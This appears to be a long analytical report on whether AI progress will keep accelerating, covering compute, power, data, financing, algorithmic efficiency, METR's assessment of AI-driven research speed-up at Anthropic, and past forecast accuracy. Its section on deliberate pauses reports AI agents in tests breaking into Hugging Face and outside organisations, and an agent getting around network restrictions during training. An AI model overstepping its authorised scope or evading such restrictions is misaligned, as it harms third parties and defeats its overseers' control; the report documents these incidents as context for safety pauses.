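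Chips also need fast memory, because they must fetch a model's weights repeatedly as it generates text, and they sit idle when memory is slow. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch AI index that includes memory and the connections between chips, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Memory does not seem to have held back total capacity for agents so far, though demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

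*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) projected that by 2030 chipmakers could supply enough hardware for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Grok 4's training run, the largest Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If the largest runs grew fivefold each year from there, they would reach the bottom of the range in late 2028 and the central figure in early 2030.

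Supply has grown quickly since that study. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, doubled within one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Even if shipments stayed at that quarterly rate, Broadcom alone would ship the equivalent of 20 million in two and a half years, the low end of what Sevilla and colleagues projected for 2030. But many companies share those chips, and one developer needs a large number of them for a training run.

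### Power and building time

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth, 3.3-fold a year, is slower than the growth in training compute.

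The next known record for computing capacity at a single site is further off than this trend implies. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that level first, the record's doubling time from November 2026 will be nearly 11 months. Developers can get around the limit of a single site by training one model across several.

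Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that larger projects take longer to deliver, and that investors unsure of their returns will want to see results from one project before paying for the next. If so, a power shortage would first lengthen the waits between large increases in compute, well before compute reached any fixed limit.

### Text and practice material

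Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words and would grow by 50% by 2030. A training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 1,700 trillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The text of the 2030 web would provide only about 1,000 trillion, including junk and duplicates. Images, audio and video might triple the usable total to about 3,000 trillion, so the run is possible in principle, but only if developers can use most of this data.

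The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that there will be no new natural text to train on. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. The prediction is plausible if developers find no substitute for natural text, but they have been working on substitutes for some time. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI describes a shift from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic data. It also says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

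Developers can keep paying people, or using models, to make more practice environments, so there is no fixed supply to run out. Ord and other critics object that companies build them only for tasks whose results a computer can check, and only where the industry cares enough to pay.

### Who pays for it

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Four more years of 77% growth would take the total past $7 trillion in 2030, or about 6% of today's world economy. Axios notes in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that part of such budgets goes to leases and power contracts for later years, and that the industry still isn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Computing is getting cheaper, but its use is growing so fast that total spending keeps rising.

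These companies have paid for much of this from their own earnings. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings, and the pace of spending would depend more on what lenders and investors believe.

So far investors have been willing to finance AI compute. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It used Anthropic as a test case because the company was planning infrastructure far beyond what its profits could cover. In November, Scripps News reported that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever.

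OpenAI's answer to arguments like Ord's is that the value of its models also grows exponentially and pays for the next round. A participant in the discussion thread with Ord adds that doing a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. If so, customers would accept costs that rise faster than task length. If the latest reports are right, OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled each year, roughly matching the growth in its compute spending. This has worked so far, but slower revenue growth would soon slow chip purchases.

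### Better algorithms as a substitute for chips

Developers short of chips would rely more on algorithmic efficiency, usually stated as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Estimates differ widely. The lowest well-known figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, and the middle one comes from later work by Ho and colleagues on putting benchmarks on a common scale. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The last column assumes that training compute also grows fivefold a year.

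| Yearly efficiency gain | What it covers | Efficiency's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 41% |
| 6× | Models at the frontier of capability | 53% |
| 16–60× | Matching earlier models' abilities, 2023–2025, including later training | 63–72% |

The highest estimate is for catching up with an existing model. A developer doing this can copy the model's methods or train a smaller model on its output, while the first developer to reach an ability has no such model to learn from. DistilBERT, an early example of training on another model's output, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The estimates of 16 and 60 differ because MIRI combined its results in two ways. The median across capability levels is 16, and an average with subjective weights is 60.

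The middle estimate is fragile for another reason. Ho and colleagues calculate the yearly gain as

efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k),

where Δb is the yearly rise in capability that extra compute doesn't explain, and k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297 give a gain of about 6. Llama 2 alone gives about 4 and Llama 3.1 about 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Because k sits in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect.

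Efficiency can also depend on scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of what researchers measure as better algorithms may therefore be the same few inventions helping more as companies add chips. The article's author's personal best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Slower growth in compute would reduce some of the efficiency gains too, so the shares in the table probably overstate how much progress would continue without more compute.

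### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which efficiency depends entirely on compute. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the compute available for experiments sets the pace. In their model,

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute).

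γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1%, and r is the return to research discussed in the debate about self-improvement. If a company's training and experiment budgets grow together, halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's, so a four-month doubling time becomes eight months.

The model requires γ to stay constant as compute grows. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The relationship held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute, with some flattening at the highest compute levels, but two families are limited evidence.

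They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two years late.

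A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months for a year, then every eight months. It still reaches a working month, about 167 hours, on schedule after eight months, but it takes 33 months instead of 23 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

The dates forecast by Whitfill and colleagues already look too late, because they started from the old seven-month trend and GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a work week in September 2026. Their strict link between compute and horizons also fits the recent record poorly, since horizon growth sped up in 2024 even as growth in chip supply slowed. METR, which found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in late 2026, ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the company's faster progress, according to Scripps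 News. Whitfill and colleagues also assume there will be no explosion driven by software alone, so people who expect one will not accept their forecast. Compute still matters in less strict versions of their model. When they added human researchers, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also choose to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got around network restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved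 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during tests, said in August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Pauses this short have little effect on a trend. At a four-month doubling time, two lost weeks leave the horizon about 8% lower than it would have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. A six-month halt across the industry would lower the horizon by a factor of 2.8, at least at first. Builders would keep finishing data centres, so developers could resume with more chips and recover some of the lost time.

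On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators may find reasons to stop, but neither promise limits how fast a company can improve its models.

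Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers to one that doesn't. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it now makes an exception to pausing when it has no significant lead over competitors.

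Developments since October give little sign of a slower pace. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, over a period that includes the weeks in which Amodei made his appeal. When critics objected to the redactions in METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish told them that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to Scripps News. His reason is sensible, but such secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company is limiting its own pace.

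### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Anyone who extends a doubling time into the future assumes that the inputs will keep growing and that nobody will stop the work. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability scores to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. They warn that slower growth in compute could make this estimate too high and that AI-assisted research could make it too low. The range reflects uncertainty about the past trend, so it doesn't include the chance that the trend changes.

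A forecaster can include the chance of a slowdown or pause in her estimate. Suppose she gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by 2029 if compute keeps growing and no long pause occurs, and a 20% chance otherwise. If she thinks a slowdown or pause is 40% likely, her overall forecast is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. Someone who reads only the 70% will think she is much more confident than she is. If a pause delays the milestone, that alone won't show that her 70% was wrong.

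## How much AI already speeds up AI research

If AI takes over enough of the research, progress could stay fast even as chips, power and data become harder to add. For most of 2026, the public had only AI companies' own statements to judge this by. The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up by then.

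### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured.

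Three recent models that Anthropic had not released were important to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. A model can start helping with research on that day, months before the public can use it.

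### Two growth rates and their ratio

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured this on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, the year after October 2025 brings about as much progress as 23 months at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

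The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only how precisely each model's score is known, and the answer also depends on how the analyst fits the scores. When METR tried other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, although 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost all the estimates were near 2. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence other than scores. Most of the team, though not all, settled on "around twice", and METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

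Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Only the first explanation would mean that the speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

### A jump, a late start or a lasting change

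Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs often bring a one-time jump in ability. 80,000 Hours reports that Toby Ord raised this objection and estimated that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before after allowing for such a jump. If the old rate was 15 points a year, his estimate implies roughly 21 points of ordinary growth in the past year and a jump of about 8. dprkay did a similar analysis that excluded Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the data quite well.

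METR concluded that a jump alone could not explain the scores, because the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Ord's adjustment is reasonable if the earlier period contained no similar jump. If it did, he should remove that one too, and the ratio would rise again.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. In the public ECI data, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, and the data show no second doubling for either company. The break in Anthropic's trend could therefore be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of the time were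 too weak.

This is the best public objection, because it explains the same scores with a cause that has already sped up progress once. It also weakens one argument for METR's view. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thinks that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it lasted. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, even though it began before agents could have contributed much, so a change in training method can evidently raise the rate of progress for a long time.

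METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It says causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's role grew and had become the largest by October 2026. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to critics of the graph that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he checked it against public data, but says the check convinced him.

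| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9× |
| METR, other choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4× |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump and leaving out Sonnet models | 1.63× |

Every row is above 1, so Anthropic's models probably did start improving faster. We can't tell from the public scores whether the pace rose by half or doubled, and the scores are even weaker evidence about the cause.

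### From 1.9 to 1.7

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up and guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

The AI Futures Project post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's estimates that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to 1.72. If the causes multiply rather than add, AI's part is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7.

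The figure depends on estimates of the total speed-up and of AI's share of it, and both are uncertain. If AI's share was 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up puts AI's contribution between 1.24 and 2.6. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, its contribution would be 1.45. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

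### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

A 1.7-fold speed-up is smaller than the productivity gains that people claim for AI tools, but the two figures measure different things. AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, and researchers contribute mainly to the algorithms. That work also requires chips for experiments, so making researchers faster speeds up only part of it.

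In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubling of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning uses round numbers and has three steps.

1. Suppose half of normal progress comes from training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress, they must improve two and a half times as fast.
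2. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding algorithms, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers must then work 3², or nine times, as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra gives a range of four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the new pace for months, the boost to labour has to keep growing, so she thinks that by now it may need to be about tenfold.

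The first two steps fit in one formula:

s = 1 + w × (U^a − 1)

Here s is the speed-up of overall progress, U is the speed-up of the researchers' work, w is the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, and a is the weight of labour in finding them. If w and a are both one half and AI doubles the researchers' speed, overall progress becomes only 1.2 times as fast. To reach the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7, researchers would have to work nearly six times as fast.

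Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would duplicate each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as AI being as valuable to Anthropic as letting its technical employees work four hours for every hour that passes, without AI. Those hours include meetings, reading and thinking, so a tool that only makes coding four times as fast falls well short of it.

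The result of this calculation is also very sensitive to METR's headline figure. If the true speed-up is Ord's 1.4 and 80% of it is due to AI, AI's contribution is 1.32, and researchers need to work only two to three times as fast. That would be a large but fairly ordinary gain from a good tool. If the speed-up is 1.9, with the same 80%, they need to work four to six times as fast. The two figures come from different ways of fitting a line to a few benchmark scores, and that disagreement leads to a much larger one about how much faster the company's researchers are working.

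### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report productivity gains large enough to produce the speed-up METR found. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that gain from Claude Mythos 5. In April, the company's engineers had estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview.

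The table applies the formula to these reports. The second column weights labour and experiment compute equally. The third gives labour one third of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation of how much chips matter. Both columns assume that half of normal progress comes from better algorithms, and neither includes Cotra's third step.

| Researchers work faster by | Overall progress, labour weighted one half | Overall progress, labour weighted one third |
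|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 4× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 6× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 12× | 2.2× | 1.6× |

A twelvefold gain would make progress 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast, which is compatible with METR's result. This agreement is weak support, since the weights are guesses and other guesses would give a different answer. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and individual speedups may not carry over to the whole company. For example, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days still has to wait for a training run.

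METR made a similar complaint earlier, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, and criticised its sample size, coarse questions and framing by Anthropic. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge such things, a problem that had appeared in its 2025 trial with developers. The full text, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence it had not published. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

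Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked, but had made them three times as fast. The gain in speed tends to exceed the gain in value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. The same workers put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Anthropic's staff report much larger and faster-growing gains. This may be because they have better models than outsiders do and use them for work that suits the models, but working for the company that makes the models may also bias their answers.

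Counts of code don't rely on self-assessment, but they can overstate productivity gains. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

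Eight times as much code might only double research output. If coding has one third of the weight in research output and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2. The weak point is Kwa's assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If half of the new lines are padding or do unneeded work, the multiplier falls to 1.6.

The interviews are more useful than the polls for explaining how AI helps. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. Another said the team had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This helps most when an experiment takes little compute but is tedious to program, and less when it needs a large training run.

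### Research that AI leads

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads rather than helps with. It reported in a September post that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

The rise accounts for little of the speed-up METR measured. Suppose the 26% refers to working time and Claude does that part instantly. Researchers could then work at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, and by the formula above overall progress would speed up by less than a tenth. Most of any larger effect has to come from the other 74%, where people do the work with Claude's help. Anthropic's staff told METR the same thing, and also described early signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found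 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September. It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Human interns need help too, so this does not refute the claim, but it means that OpenAI's researchers still have to spend time on their agents' tasks.

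Independent tests of whole research projects are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and both models are weaker than the ones Anthropic's researchers were using by October. But the failures are consistent with the other evidence that AI can already do much of the labour in a research project, but someone with good judgement still has to decide what is worth doing and whether the answer is sound.

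In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam questions whether AI is speeding up research as much as AI companies suggest. If it were, he would expect the models to improve quickly at the companies' own research tasks, but he reads OpenAI's results on those tasks as flat.

Naam's reading counts against applying METR's result to the whole industry, as does nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI's public scores show only one change of pace, in 2024. Naam's reading does not directly contradict METR's result, though, because METR studied Anthropic. A company's research can also speed up while its models' scores on its hardest tasks stay flat, if the models save enough time on easier ones.

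### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the reasons behind the 80%, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says readers therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

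METR's independence is a good reason to take that judgement seriously, but that independence has limits. One team member discussed a job at Anthropic during the period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

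The finding about bottlenecks is the hardest to assess. METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw nothing that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This matters for the feedback argument, in which a shortage of experiment compute is the main thing that could stop an acceleration. But METR's view changed several times as it received more information, and METR says it is not confident in its current one. Progress can also continue without accelerating further, so the absence of a bottleneck for a year doesn't show that the speed-up will grow.

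Even the doubling may not apply to other work. Like the ECI, AECI favours tasks that a program can check, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on a growing number of them. METR says the index may overstate improvement in general but has also sometimes understated real effects. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

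The result also depends on the baseline, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, which METR warns may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

The baseline matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra summarises the threshold as met when progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said that, by the time the threshold is met, it will take specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely.

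Anthropic's public statements moved towards the threshold over the autumn. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators, and Brinsa quotes a line in which Anthropic calls it "plausible" that the overall speed-up had already passed 2. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, put the speed-up in September at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

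McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote on the day METR's report appeared that many of its conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. In it, he promises an Anthropic report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis and its position on the threshold. Anthropic had written in its share sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, the company wrote in a later filing that it had now crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has said that it is evaluating the implications, but not what it will do in response.

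## How forecasts made before and since 2025 have turned out

METR's estimate will remain partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic without AI. Forecasts are easier to check, because forecasters commit to a number before anyone knows the answer. Since 2022, most forecasts of AI's test scores have been too low, sometimes by a wide margin. Heads of AI companies have tended to predict dates that were too early, and people who expected little change in output and employment by now have been right.

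### The 2022 tournament

Shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a proven record in scored tournaments. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers when the organisers checked the results. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

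| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but they did not underestimate technology in general. Their median forecasts for the price of green hydrogen in 2024 were $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, while the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

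The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended each quantity's current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result therefore only weakly supports extending trends in AI, where the trend itself has changed speed.

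### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Two later sets of forecasts are more useful for judging the claim about today's systems. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts for the coming year from 421 of its readers and followers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The second set comes from a panel, usually called LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. The institute compares the answers of the panel's 339 experts with those of superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel.

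| Forecasters | Made | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath: 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified: 88% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | Cybench (cybersecurity contests): 62% at the end of 2025 | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
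| LEAP experts | 2025 | FrontierMath: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP public | 2025 | FrontierMath: 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems: 14% in 2026 | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Half of the AI Digest respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents' forecasts of the next year's benchmark scores were good, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. But those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so the benchmark results can't be used to judge which group was right about the longer run.

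Even this group expected only about half of the actual revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have led to only $19.2 billion. By contrast, they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

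Some forecasters also expected too much of the models. In February 2025, 15 forecasters answering Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gave a median of 65.7%, but models reached only 40.7%. OpenAI's o3 had recently raised the record from 2% to 24%, and the forecasters may have expected more jumps of that size. The median later fell to 42.4%.

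The LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast was too low, but the comparison in the table exaggerates their error because the forecast and the outcome concern different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 42% of the problems were corrected in June 2026, after the forecast was made. If every faulty problem had a wrong answer on file, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the old version, below the experts' 75%. On the same assumption, the 40.7% score at the end of 2025 already represented about 70% of the sound problems. Progress in 2026 would then have been smaller than the raw scores imply, though the models still reached 75% about four years ahead of the experts' date. A prediction market from December 2024, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, had put the chance at 29%.

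The time-horizon forecast is the most recent and the easiest to interpret. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

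Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's old long-run trend. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. Todd, a panel member, forecast 6. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies that they also expected growth to slow soon. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would have reached eight hours by September 2027. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, with a date of 2028, while the public said 2037.

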